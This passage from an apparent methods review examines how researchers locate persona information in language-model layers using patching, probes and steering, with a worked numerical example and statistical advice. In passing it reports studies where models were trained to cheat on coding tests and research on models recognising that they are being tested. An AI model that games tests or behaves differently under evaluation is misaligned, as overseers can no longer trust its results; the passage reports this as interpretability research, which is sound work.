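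To find the layers responsible, the researchers ran the neutral conversation and replaced the residual stream at its last token, just after each layer's attention part, with the activation from the hinted conversation. They compared next-token probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The effect for each pair of conversations was

effect = 1 − divergence(patched, hinted) ÷ (divergence(neutral, hinted) + 0.005)

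They set any negative value to 0 before averaging, which can change the ranking of layers. Suppose a layer scores 0.6 on one pair of conversations and −0.6 on another, where the patch moves the prediction further from its target. The average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.3. That layer would rank above one that scores 0.25 on both.

Yan and colleagues also cap the score at 1 to limit the scores of patches that overshoot the target. But the score can't exceed 1 anyway, because a divergence is never negative. A patch that overshoots raises the divergence again, so it looks like a partial success.

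The ranking also favours late layers by construction. After the attention part of the last layer, only an MLP at the same token remains, so patching there reproduces the hinted prediction and scores 1. The researchers used the ten highest-scoring layers for each type of hint, which always include the last layer and probably several of the layers just before it.

At the chosen layers, how much the hinted and neutral activations differed predicted how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was much weaker for hints that didn't affect the recommendations. This links the activations to behaviour, but the correlation would also have to be weaker at the low-scoring layers to show that the chosen layers are special. The researchers acknowledge that the design also doesn't separate the user's identity from the subject of the hint. A model could recommend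 films related to Kwanzaa without representing anything about who the user is.

### Patching between a trained and an untrained model

The two runs can also differ in their weights rather than prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show a particular behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one fixed system prompt. Some versions then mentioned goblins only under that prompt, while others did so under almost any prompt. The researchers suspect that the habit spreads when training changes a default persona shared by all contexts, and stays confined when it changes a persona specific to one context.

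They gave the trained and untrained models the same input. As the trained model processed the prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with the untrained model's, then measured how often the behaviour still appeared. They did this separately for the tokens of the system prompt (plus the marker that opens the user's message) and for the tokens that open the assistant's reply.

The effects were largest in the middle layers, and the researchers used layers 11–19 to compare versions. (Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.) In versions that mentioned goblins only under the training prompt, patching the system prompt sharply reduced these mentions, while patching the opening of the reply did little. A version trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins widely, showed the opposite. For a second behaviour, cheating on coding tests, the opening of the reply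 mattered more in most versions, but the system prompt mattered more in those whose cheating was more confined.

The peak in the middle layers is less informative than this contrast. Both models receive the same text, so if training doesn't change the embeddings, there is no difference for patching to remove at the start, and only a small one after the first few layers. No later layer uses the last layer's output at the system prompt tokens. The effect of patching those tokens must therefore be close to zero at both ends of the model, whatever behaviour the model has learned.

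Zhao and colleagues suggest that the opening of the reply may carry the shared default persona and that the system prompt may carry the local one. A simpler explanation is also possible. A model that mentions goblins under every prompt doesn't need information from the system prompt to do so, so changing the activations there shouldn't affect that behavior, with or without a shared persona.

### False negatives and false positives

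A patch can fail to change the answer because the model has a second copy of the information. Suppose layers 10 and 14 both copy the name to the final token, and the model answers "Ada" if at least one copy is Ada's. Replacing either copy with Max's in the Ada run doesn't change the answer, so neither layer seems to matter. Inserting one of Ada's copies into the Max run does change it. If the model answered "Ada" only when both copies were Ada's, replacing one would change the answer, but inserting one would not. Patching in both directions, and at several layers at once, is therefore worthwhile.

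Later layers may also compensate for a change. If patching an MLP directly adds 3 to the difference between the two names' logits, and later layers subtract 2 in response, the total effect is only 1. Measuring the direct effect separately would reveal the larger contribution. When Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers from models, the models kept most of their accuracy, which either spare copies or compensation could explain.

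Activation patching can give false positives because it mixes activations in a way that no prompt would produce. After a patch at the name in layer 12, that token represents Ada while later tokens still hold information about Max. This mixture may disrupt the model and change its answer for reasons unrelated to Ada. Using prompts that differ in one token keeps the mismatch small, but the experiment still needs a control, such as a patch from an unrelated prompt or a random vector of similar size. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) used random patches in a study of typos and similar errors. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching activations from the error-free text into the first third of the layers rescued 73 per cent of failed answers, compared with 20.5 per cent for random patches. A patch can therefore rescue an answer without supplying the right information.

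The output measure can mislead too. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 5, 6, 1 and 0, and A is correct. If a patch lowers D to −4 and changes nothing else, the average logit falls by 1, so Poonia and Jain's measure records an effect of +1 in favour of A. But A still trails B by 1, and the model still chooses B. Poonia and Jain guard against this by also counting how often the correct letter ends up with the highest logit.

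Normalising also magnifies accidental changes when m differs little between the donor and recipient runs. If the difference is only 0.1, an accidental change of 0.05 counts as an effect of 0.5. Yan and colleagues therefore leave out the 40 per cent of conversation pairs whose predictions differ least.

### When patches and probes point to different depths

Two studies of content other than identity and persona compared patching with a measure of what a layer contains, and found that the two methods pointed to different layers. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The person leaving is John, but a model that picks the nearest name will answer "Mary". They trained probes at every layer to identify the right person. They then copied activations at both names and the verb from a donor sentence into another sentence of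 the same type, and measured how often a wrong answer became right. From this rate they subtracted the rate for donor sentences that the model had itself answered wrongly.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Net rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
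| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the two instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers later than the probe did. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning leaves the information readable at the same depth but changes where the model can use it.

The ten-layer gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers began each patching sweep at the probe's best layer, so they couldn't have found an earlier peak. For the type of sentence in the table, the best probe in the smaller instruction-tuned model was at layer 19, which would reduce that model's gap to seven layers. In the 14B model, patching worked about equally well at several layers from 22 onwards. That model originally got only five of the 24 sentences of this type wrong, so its rescue rate depends on very few sentences.

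The smaller model's peak at layer 26 is also odd, because Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, which leaves at most two attention steps to carry a change from the sentence to the answer. For sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where the nearest name is correct, patching at layer 27 of the 14B model had the opposite effect. Donors that the model had answered correctly did worse than the others by 0.42. The study is good evidence that the best layers for probing and patching can differ, but weaker evidence for how far apart they are.

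Labiosa and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. They added typos, scanning errors and similar noise to school mathematics problems, and measured how far each layer's activations moved from those for the clean text. They also patched clean activations into the noisy run and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. In Llama-3-8B, the noise moved the activations further in deeper layers, but patching worked best at layer 1. Across the layers of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, the two measures correlated at between −0.72 and −0.88. The researchers estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent points, because neighbouring layers are so similar.

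Part of the early peak may arise simply because the answers are many tokens long. Each new token attends to the problem's stored keys and values at every layer. A patch to the problem's tokens at layer 1 cleans the stored vectors in nearly all the layers above it, whereas a patch at layer 25 leaves those in the first 25 layers noisy. Early patches would have the same advantage in a study that measured Ada's whole replies instead of her next word.

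The experiment also included a check that identity studies could copy. The researchers patched every layer at once, which should solve every failed problem if the patch replaces everything that the noise changed. This solved all the failed problems in Phi-3.5 and 90 per cent in Llama-3-8B, but only 60 to 67 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers treated models below 80 per cent as exploratory. Typos can change the number of tokens, so the clean and noisy activations may not have lined up. Two personas with descriptions of different lengths would cause the same problem.

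Labiosa and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by training small additions to the weights in groups of neighbouring layers. This worked poorly in the early layers, where patching had worked well. In Llama-3-8B, training layers 5–9 lowered accuracy on noisy problems by 6.4 percentage points, while training the last few layers raised it by 1.1. They point out that a patch supplies the right activation for each problem, whereas a trained addition applies one learned correction to every input, including those that need none. A layer where copying Ada's activation changes the reply may therefore be a poor place to make one fixed change in every conversation.

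## Steering as a test of location

Steering adds the same vector to a layer's activations in every conversation while the model generates text. The layer where this has the most effect is not necessarily where the persona is located. For example, adding Ada's persona vector at layer 20 might make the model answer like a ship's doctor, while adding it at other layers does little, even if her persona is not at layer 20.

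### A sweep over the layers

To test layer l, a researcher gives the model neutral prompts and changes the activation at each token to

h(l) + α × v(l)

where v(l) is Ada's persona vector and α, the coefficient, sets the strength. A second model then scores the replies, usually from 0 to 100, for how strongly they express the persona, and separately for fluency. Repeating this at every layer and several strengths gives a curve over depth. A negative coefficient pushes away from the persona, so that test needs prompts that bring the persona out.

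Some outcome measures are more informative than others. *Persona Vectors in Games* steers at layer 20 and uses three measures: a trait score, the model's decisions (such as how much money it shares), and the projection of its layer-20 activations onto the persona vector. If the researcher records the projection after adding the vector, it rises automatically, even if the reply stays the same. The amount of money shared changes only if later layers respond to the added vector.

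The fluency score is necessary because a strong push can break the text, which can look like a successful removal. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from experiments that change a model's weights to stop it adopting a persona. Two existing methods seemed to remove most of the rudeness from an impolite Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 74 and 75 out of 100 for forgetting. But the quality of the replies was about 1 out of 100, and the judge could rate only 19 and 3 of the 250 replies for rudeness.

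Researchers therefore often set a minimum for fluency. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, and keeps the combination of layer and coefficient with the highest trait score among those that average at least 75 for coherence. It tests each combination on only five questions, so small differences between the two layers could be due to chance. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) uses the largest coefficient that keeps average fluency at 3.5 or more on a five-point scale, whether it steers towards the trait or away from it.

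### Matching the strength to the layer

Activations get longer with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length has a much larger effect in early layers than in late ones. By Hollowell's measurements of Gemma 2 27B, a vector of length 1,000 would be slightly longer than the typical activation after layer 0, but only 2 per cent as long as the typical one after the last layer. Steering each layer in turn at this strength would probably produce gibberish at the first layers and no visible change at the last ones, regardless of where the persona information was.

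*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the push to the activation:

new activation = h + α × |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

The last term has length 1, so α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. At every layer and in every model, a value of 0.1 means the push is 10 per cent as long as the activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets the strength as a fraction of the norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses ordinary coefficients but reports the equivalent fraction for each.

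Using each layer's own persona vector with the same coefficient only partly solves the problem, because persona vectors also tend to lengthen with depth, but not necessarily at the same rate as the activations. Suppose Ada's vector is 5 per cent as long as the typical activation at layer 10 and 15 per cent at layer 20. A coefficient of 2 then gives a push of 10 per cent of the typical activation's length at layer 10 and 30 per cent at layer 20. Steering might have a stronger effect at layer 20 only because the relative push there is three times as large.

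The sweep in *PERSONA* (2026) is open to this objection because it used a coefficient of 1 at every layer. *PERSONA* steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the high and low ends of the Big Five traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Layer 20 had the highest average trait score, 71.4 out of 100, and was best for eight of the ten vectors. Its match with the attention layer that Izawa and colleagues found in the same model is weaker evidence than it seems, because their steering test didn't equalise the strength either.

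Unscaled vectors can still be useful because, with a coefficient of 1, the push is as long as the average shift the persona produces at that layer. The sweep then measures the effect of a natural-sized shift. A sweep with equal fractions measures how sensitive each layer is to the persona's direction. Using the strongest push that keeps the text fluent at each layer measures how much control that layer offers. The three sweeps could peak at different layers in the same model.

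### Choosing a layer by its effect

Many of these studies follow *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which developed an automated way to monitor and control character traits. According to *SYNC* (2026), the method takes the difference in means between paired replies to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. This gives a candidate vector at every layer. Chen and colleagues steer with each candidate and choose the layer where steering is most effective.

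This is a sensible rule for finding a useful control, but the trait's location isn't the only thing that can affect which layer steers best. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, so a component at layer 20 can read it even if no layer before 20 normally writes the trait. Steering can therefore work well before the point where the trait normally appears. It can also fail after that point, because too few layers remain to turn the vector into different words. When the answer is many tokens long, steering at early layers also has the same advantage as patching at early layers.

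*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) combines two of these factors to predict that steering works best where a layer has both readable information and enough layers after it. The paper tested three omni-modal models, which process sound and images as well as text. The best layers for probing were between 29 and 100 per cent of the way through the network, while the best layers for steering were between 48 and 74 per cent. In one model, MiniCPM, probing worked best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19, nine layers later than the two factors predicted. The paper suggests that each model may have a minimum depth before which steering has little effect, but it offers no independent way to measure that depth.

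Probe accuracy sometimes indicates where steering will work. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, the accuracy of an age probe in HuBERT correlated at 0.64 with the benefit of steering, and the two peaked one layer apart. For a speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was practically zero, with the probe most accurate at layer 9 and steering most effective at layer 23.

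The best layer may also depend little on the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, found that the best steering layers clustered so tightly across traits that one layer was nearly optimal for almost all of them. Either the model represents all these traits at the same depth, or that depth suits steering in general. Testing each layer with a vector for something unrelated to character, such as answering in French, would help distinguish these explanations.

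A failure to steer is just as ambiguous. In *Stories in Space* (2026), probes read several properties of a story almost as well at layer 9 as at any other layer, but steering along the probe's direction at that layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers, but it lasted to the output when a range of layers was steered together. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers cancel the change. Growth in the residual stream could also contribute, since a vector of fixed length becomes a smaller part of the stream at each layer.

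### A persona screen that checks separation against steering

*LLM Persona Unlearning* shows how much the results of separation and steering can differ for personas. Li, Shi and colleagues needed one layer at which to train each persona away. They tested five undesirable personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) in six models, and paired each with a desirable counterpart, such as "respectful" for "impolite". They computed persona vectors from the models' replies but measured separation at the last token of the prompt.

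For 30 questions, they projected the activation under the persona prompt and the activation under the counterpart prompt onto the layer's persona direction. They then ranked the layers by Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two mean projections ÷ typical standard deviation within each group

Ties went to the layer with the higher AUC, the probability that a random persona prompt has a larger projection than a random counterpart prompt. An AUC of 1.00 means every persona prompt had a larger projection than every counterpart prompt. Many layers in Llama and Qwen reached this value, so AUC alone couldn't rank them.

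The researchers then ran a steering test on the six layers with the highest d. They subtracted twice the persona vector at every token and measured how far the trait score dropped. Among the layers whose drop was within three points of the largest, they chose the one with the highest d. Layer numbers start at 1.

For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 had the highest d, but the steering test selected layer 16, where steering lowered expression from 100 to 56.83. Under the selection rule, layer 15 must have fallen more than three points short of the best result. However, the two layers are adjacent, and the test used only 30 questions.

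For the hallucinating persona in Gemma-4-12B, the two groups of prompts were about nine standard deviations apart at the chosen layer, 42 (d = 9.07, AUC = 1.00). Yet steering there lowered expression by only 1.50 points, from 96.83 to 95.33. The selection rule implies that steering at any of the six shortlisted layers lowered it by no more than 4.50 points. For the other four personas in this model, the chosen layers were between 20 and 33, and steering lowered expression by 9 to 42 points. Steering at one of those layers might have worked for hallucination too, but the researchers would have tested it only if the layer had ranked in the top six for separation.

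The very high d may be partly due to the design of the screen. The screen used a single pair of instructions, so the spread within each group came only from the questions, and any consistent effect of the instructions' wording added to the separation between the groups.

The steering test has its own weaknesses. It used unscaled vectors, so their relative strength could differ between layers, and its selection rule didn't include fluency. Despite the weak steering result at layer 42, Li, Shi and colleagues raised the forgetting score for hallucination from 7.9 to 75.5 out of 100 by training all the model's weights to reduce the projection at that layer, although reply quality fell from 80 to 68. Unlike a vector added at layer 42, the training could change how earlier layers produced the activation there and how later layers used it.

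### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Similar mismatches had already appeared in research on factual knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether locating a fact helps to change it. They used causal tracing to study 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restores the original activations at a few layers to see whether the correct answer returns. They also rewrote each fact by editing the weights of a single MLP, and repeated this at nine layers.

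If facts were easiest to edit where tracing found them, editing success should have correlated positively with the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

This result may partly reflect how well the edits worked. Average success was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so most layers had little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance, even though the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent on average. They suggest that many layers could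 store a given fact but only some happen to. An edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the same assumption for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The paper used probes to select the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Adding the average difference in activation between true and false answers at these heads made the replies more truthful. It also worked much better than the same procedure at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right location.

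The selected heads' advantage over random ones largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the vectors to produce truthful answers instead of computing them from averages. Optimised edits at the selected heads, and at many of the random sets, worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, matched the full training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores.

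These edits were less local than their description suggests. The trained vector affected only the chosen heads, but its strength varied with the input and, as the method is written, could depend on the output of every head in the layer. An edit at one random head could therefore use information from the 31 others. Training can also create an effect that a head doesn't normally have. The experiment shows that when an edit is flexible enough, its success at a location is weak evidence that the information is there. It doesn't rule out that the selected heads play a special part in the model's ordinary answers.

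### Redundant and opposing layers

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) give a more detailed account of why a well-located behaviour can resist steering. They tested five models on determinants and integration by parts, and collected solutions in which the only mistake was a minus sign written instead of a plus, or the reverse. They converted the residual stream at every layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last, and found the layer where the written sign's score exceeded the other sign's by the most.

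In all ten combinations of model and task, this peak fell in the last quarter of the network for 70 to 100 per cent of errors. The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers chosen in advance. At the strongest setting, this changed between 4 and 93 per cent of wrongly placed minus signs in new cases. Phi-4's peaks were among the most consistently late (97 and 100 per cent), but the subtraction changed only about 4 per cent of its wrong minus signs on each task.

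Much of the resistance comes from redundancy across layers. Removing the minus direction from one layer usually had little effect in any model, because other layers wrote the same information. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing it from five layers together cut the written sign's lead sharply, by more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contributed. Disabling the 15 layers with the largest contributions lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8 on determinants.

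In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model was writing, while layer 77 pushed towards a plus, most strongly when the model was writing a plus. Changing only layer 75 would therefore measure its effect combined with layer 77's response. Similarly, if one layer strengthened Ada's persona and the next restored the assistant, steering at the first layer could fail even though it normally contributes to Ada's replies.

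The contrast between location and steering depends partly on how strong the steering is. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the strength for each case, about half of Phi-4's signs changed. Their measure of location is also coarse, since the last quarter of an 80-layer model contains 20 layers. It favours late layers because it reads every layer with the settings of the last one, so an early layer that represented the sign along a different direction would appear not to represent it at all.

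The experiment's controls are more useful for persona research than its percentages. Random vectors of the same length changed only one of 923 signs, so the effect depended on the direction. But subtracting the minus direction also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama's determinants and none of the 72 correct plus signs, so the direction represented the minus sign rather than a mistake. Likewise, Ada's vector might mostly represent formal medical language, and replies to neutral questions wouldn't reveal this.

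### Comparisons that would support a location

Steering can show that a vector is sufficient to produce a persona, which probes and variance scores cannot. If adding Ada's vector at layer 20 makes the model answer as Ada, later layers must be able to turn that vector into her behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally puts the information at that layer, or that it would fail to answer as Ada without that information. Several comparisons could narrow the claim, all with the added vector scaled to the size of the activations and the same minimum for fluency.

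| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector at layer 20 | Any disturbance of this size changes the replies |
| The pirate's vector at layer 20 | Any persona vector produces the same change |
| An unrelated vector, such as one for French, at every layer | Layer 20 is a good place to steer towards anything |
| Ada's layer-20 vector at other layers | The direction matters more than the depth |
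| Optimised vectors at randomly chosen layers | Most layers can produce Ada with the right vector |
| Removing Ada's direction at layer 20 under her own prompt | The model has other copies of the information |

A random vector is the weakest of these controls. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to most directions the model uses, so it may have almost no effect. The pirate's vector is a stricter control because the model responds to it. The outcome measure should also be specific. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* scores a push towards Paris by how much it favours words for Paris over words for Tokyo. For Ada, the equivalent would be to compare medical words with legal ones, since a general shift towards formal language should raise both about equally.

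It is fairer to compare a selected layer with random layers at a similar depth than with random layers from the whole model, because middle layers tend to steer well for many traits. Suppose another measure selects layer 20 of a 32-layer model in advance, and steering then works best there. If every layer were equally likely to steer best, this would happen by chance about once in 32 tries. If only eight layers are realistic candidates, it would happen about once in eight, and the researcher would need the same result for several personas or models to make chance an unlikely explanation.

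## The measures compared on one worked example

The measures can select different layers even in a model whose workings are fully known. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Four characters in three layers

Suppose volunteers rate how caring four characters are, giving the pirate 0, the judge 1, the surgeon 2 and Ada 3. A researcher names one character in a prompt to a three-layer model and records the activation at the name after each layer, counting from 1. Each activation has only two numbers, and these are the means:

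| | Rating | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 0 | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Judge | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| Surgeon | 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Ada | 3 | (0, −1) | (1.5, 0) | (0, −10) |

Changing the wording before the name scatters the activations around these means. Each number has a standard deviation of 0.1 in layers 1 and 2, and 1 in layer 3. Layer 3 is therefore layer 1 with both the means and the scatter multiplied by ten.

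Suppose also that the attention part of layer 2 copies the identity from the name to the position where the answer begins. It reads the output of layer 1, and no other attention part takes anything from the name. The measures then give these values:

| Measure, at the name | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-identity variance | 1 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Within-identity variance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
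| Variance ratio | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Silhouette (approximate) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Profile correlation | −0.63 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| Four-way probe, accuracy | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe for the judge against the rest, accuracy | almost 100% | 75% | almost 100% |
| Cosine similarity of Ada's vector with the previous layer's | – | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of patching the name | 1 | 0 | 0 |

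Between-identity variance is highest in layer 3, although the characters are arranged there exactly as in layer 1, only on a larger scale. The variance ratio and the silhouette are unaffected by scale. The ratio is highest in layer 2 because the pirate and Ada are far apart there, but the silhouette is lowest in that layer because it depends on the nearest other character, who is 1 away in layer 2 and 1.41 away in layer 1.

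The profile correlation picks out layer 2, the only layer that puts the characters in order of their ratings. In layer 1, the pirate and the judge are on opposite sides although their ratings are neighbours, and so are the surgeon and Ada, which makes the correlation negative. (These are ordinary Pearson correlations. The rank correlation used earlier would give −0.67, 1.00 and −0.67.)

A four-way probe separates the characters at every layer, because its boundaries can lie at least five standard deviations from every mean. A probe that only distinguishes the judge from everyone else fails in layer 2. The characters lie on a line there, with the judge between the pirate and the surgeon, and a single boundary can't separate the judge from both. Its accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent, which it could also reach by always answering "not the judge". The probe for the surgeon fails in the same way.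 The four-way probe succeeds because it gives each character a separate score, and the judge's only has to be the highest of the four around −0.5. A study that trained one-against-rest probes might wrongly conclude that layer 2 had lost information about the judge.

Ada's vector, measured from the average of the four, turns 90 degrees at layer 2 and again at layer 3. The second turn takes it back to its original direction, so a large turn can happen without the model adding anything new.

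Patching at the name position changes the answer only at layer 1, where the correlation is negative. At layer 2, where the correlation is perfect, replacing the pirate's activation with Ada's at that position leaves the answer unchanged, because the answer position already has a copy of the identity. The model still uses the identity, and patching layer 2 at the answer position would change the answer completely.

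### A perfect correlation with a p-value of 0.08

The perfect correlation at layer 2 would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Of the 24 possible orders of the four characters, two give a correlation of 1.00, the real order and its reverse, because the ratings are evenly spaced and reversing them leaves the distances unchanged. The permutation p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 24, or 0.083. With five evenly spaced characters, it could fall to 2 ÷ 120, or 0.017.

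Because of the same symmetry, the correlation doesn't show which end of the line is the caring one. To find out, the researcher would have to compare the characters' positions on the line directly with their ratings, preferably for characters that weren't used to find the line.

### Crossing identities with templates and questions

A real study needs more identities and must vary the rest of the prompt independently of them. For example, pairing each of 24 identities with every combination of 10 templates and 20 questions gives 4,800 prompts. Every identity then appears with the same templates and questions, so none can look distinctive just because it came with an unusual prompt.

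The researcher should record activations both at the name and where the answer begins. Comparing the last token with an average over the prompt is also useful. Kozlowski and colleagues did this for political personas in Llama 3.1 8B and found nearly the same pattern of differences between personas in both read-outs, with a correlation of 0.95, but the differences were about half as large in the average. Using the average instead of the last token would therefore hardly change a profile correlation but would sharply reduce a variance.

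For each layer, the researcher can then split the mean activation for identity i in template t into four parts:

m(i,t) = overall mean + identity effect(i) + template effect(t) + interaction(i,t)

The identity effect is the identity's average over all templates minus the overall mean, and the template effect is the template's average over all identities minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of each mean after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Suppose activations are single numbers, and Ada's means are 8 in one template and 4 in another, while the pirate's are 2 in both. The overall mean is 4, the identity effects are +2 and −2, the template effects are +1 and −1, and each interaction is +1 or −1. The average squares are 4 for identity, 1 for template and 1 for interaction, so identity accounts for two-thirds of the variance between these means.

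Random variation makes each of these squares too large. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the observations into two halves, estimating every effect in each half, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average, so the product averages zero when there is no effect.

They applied the method to words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. In six models, the interaction between word and class made up less than 1 per cent of the total at the embedding and, for nouns and verbs, 10 to 24 per cent at the deepest layer. A probe given only the interaction could still distinguish the classes with 94 per cent accuracy in the largest Pythia model they tested. If identities and templates behave similarly, an average over templates will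 describe Ada less completely in late layers, and what it leaves out may matter.

A small interaction needs cautious interpretation, though. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between word and class. Even on those languages, the non-linear networks represented an interaction distinguishable from zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

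Researchers need several prompts for each combination of identity and template. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows why, although it studied model decisions rather than activations. Two language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models explained only 1.6 per cent of the variance in decisions about the same complaint, while differences between the rewriting models explained 47 per cent. Another 39 per cent could have come either from the wording of individual rewrites or from persona effects that depended on the complaint and the rewriting model. The study could not separate these two sources because it had only one rewrite for each combination of persona, complaint and rewriting model.

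### More templates or more questions

The interactions also determine how to spend a fixed number of prompts. If V stands for variance, and the study averages over T templates and Q questions, the reliability of the differences between identities is roughly

reliability = V(identity) ÷ (V(identity) + V(identity × template) ÷ T + V(identity × question) ÷ Q)

This leaves out the remaining noise, which depends only on the total number of prompts. Suppose the three variances are 4, 4 and 1. With 100 prompts per identity, one template with 100 questions gives a reliability of 0.50, while ten templates with ten questions each give 0.89.

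Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an extreme case of this in research on whether models recognise that they are being tested. Such studies subtract activations under ordinary prompts from activations under prompts that announce a test, much as persona studies subtract a baseline. Noël paired each of six wordings for a test with each of six for ordinary use, around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged only 0.37.

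In the four Qwen2.5 models that Noël compared, the choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed to recognise tests better or worse than smaller ones. Adding more wordings would have improved the comparison between models, while adding more tasks would barely have helped. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings, assuming that models really differ as much as published scores suggest. That number may not apply to personas, but the choice of wording matters there too, because a persona vector averaged over hundreds of questions can be very stable and still mostly reflect one template.

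Averaging across templates is appropriate only when they measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a condition for treating prompt variants as a random sample. "You are Ada" and "Your name is Ada" probably meet it, but "The following was written by Ada" doesn't, because it presents Ada's text for the model to read instead of having the model speak as her. Its results therefore belong in a separate curve.

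### Choosing a layer on separate data

The highest of 32 noisy scores is usually too high, so the researcher should choose the layer using some of the templates and score it on the others, as Robbani did with attention heads. This only tests whether the result holds for new wording. To make a claim about identities in general, the researcher also needs to score the layer on identities that weren't used to choose it.

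Choosing the layer by its test score inflates the reported peak by an amount that varies between studies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested models of electrical brain recordings and found that this choice raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer in 9 of 36 cases. The inflation was much smaller, from 0.001 to 0.019, in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the letters in words. Some of the EEG benchmarks had only two or four people in their test sets. Persona studies with a handful of identities are probably more like those benchmarks than like a study of thousands of words.

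The significance test also has to account for the selection of the peak layer, as Robbani's did. The researcher compares the real peak with the highest correlation that each shuffle of the ratings produces at any layer. Because neighbouring layers respond similarly to each shuffle, this correction raises the p-value less than treating all the layers as independent tests would. In the worked example it doesn't raise the p-value at all, since only the same two orders of the ratings bring any layer to 1.00.

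The equivalent for a score based on persona vectors is to swap the persona and baseline labels in a random half of the pairs and repeat the whole analysis. Noël did this with a published set of test-detection prompts. At their best layer, the resulting meaningless directions scored 70 to 116 per cent as far from chance as the published results. A comparison with chance at a single layer would not have revealed most of this effect.

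### How far the peak can move

A significant maximum shows that the match is better than chance somewhere in the network, but not that layer 18 is better than layer 17. To compare the layers, the researcher needs to know how much the peak would move with a different sample of identities.

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the peak layer. The researcher draws 24 identities at random with replacement from the original 24, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the curve and notes the layer where it peaks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of those layers form an interval for the peak. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends leaving out the distance between an identity and its own duplicate, because that distance is zero in both the model and the ratings and would inflate the correlation.

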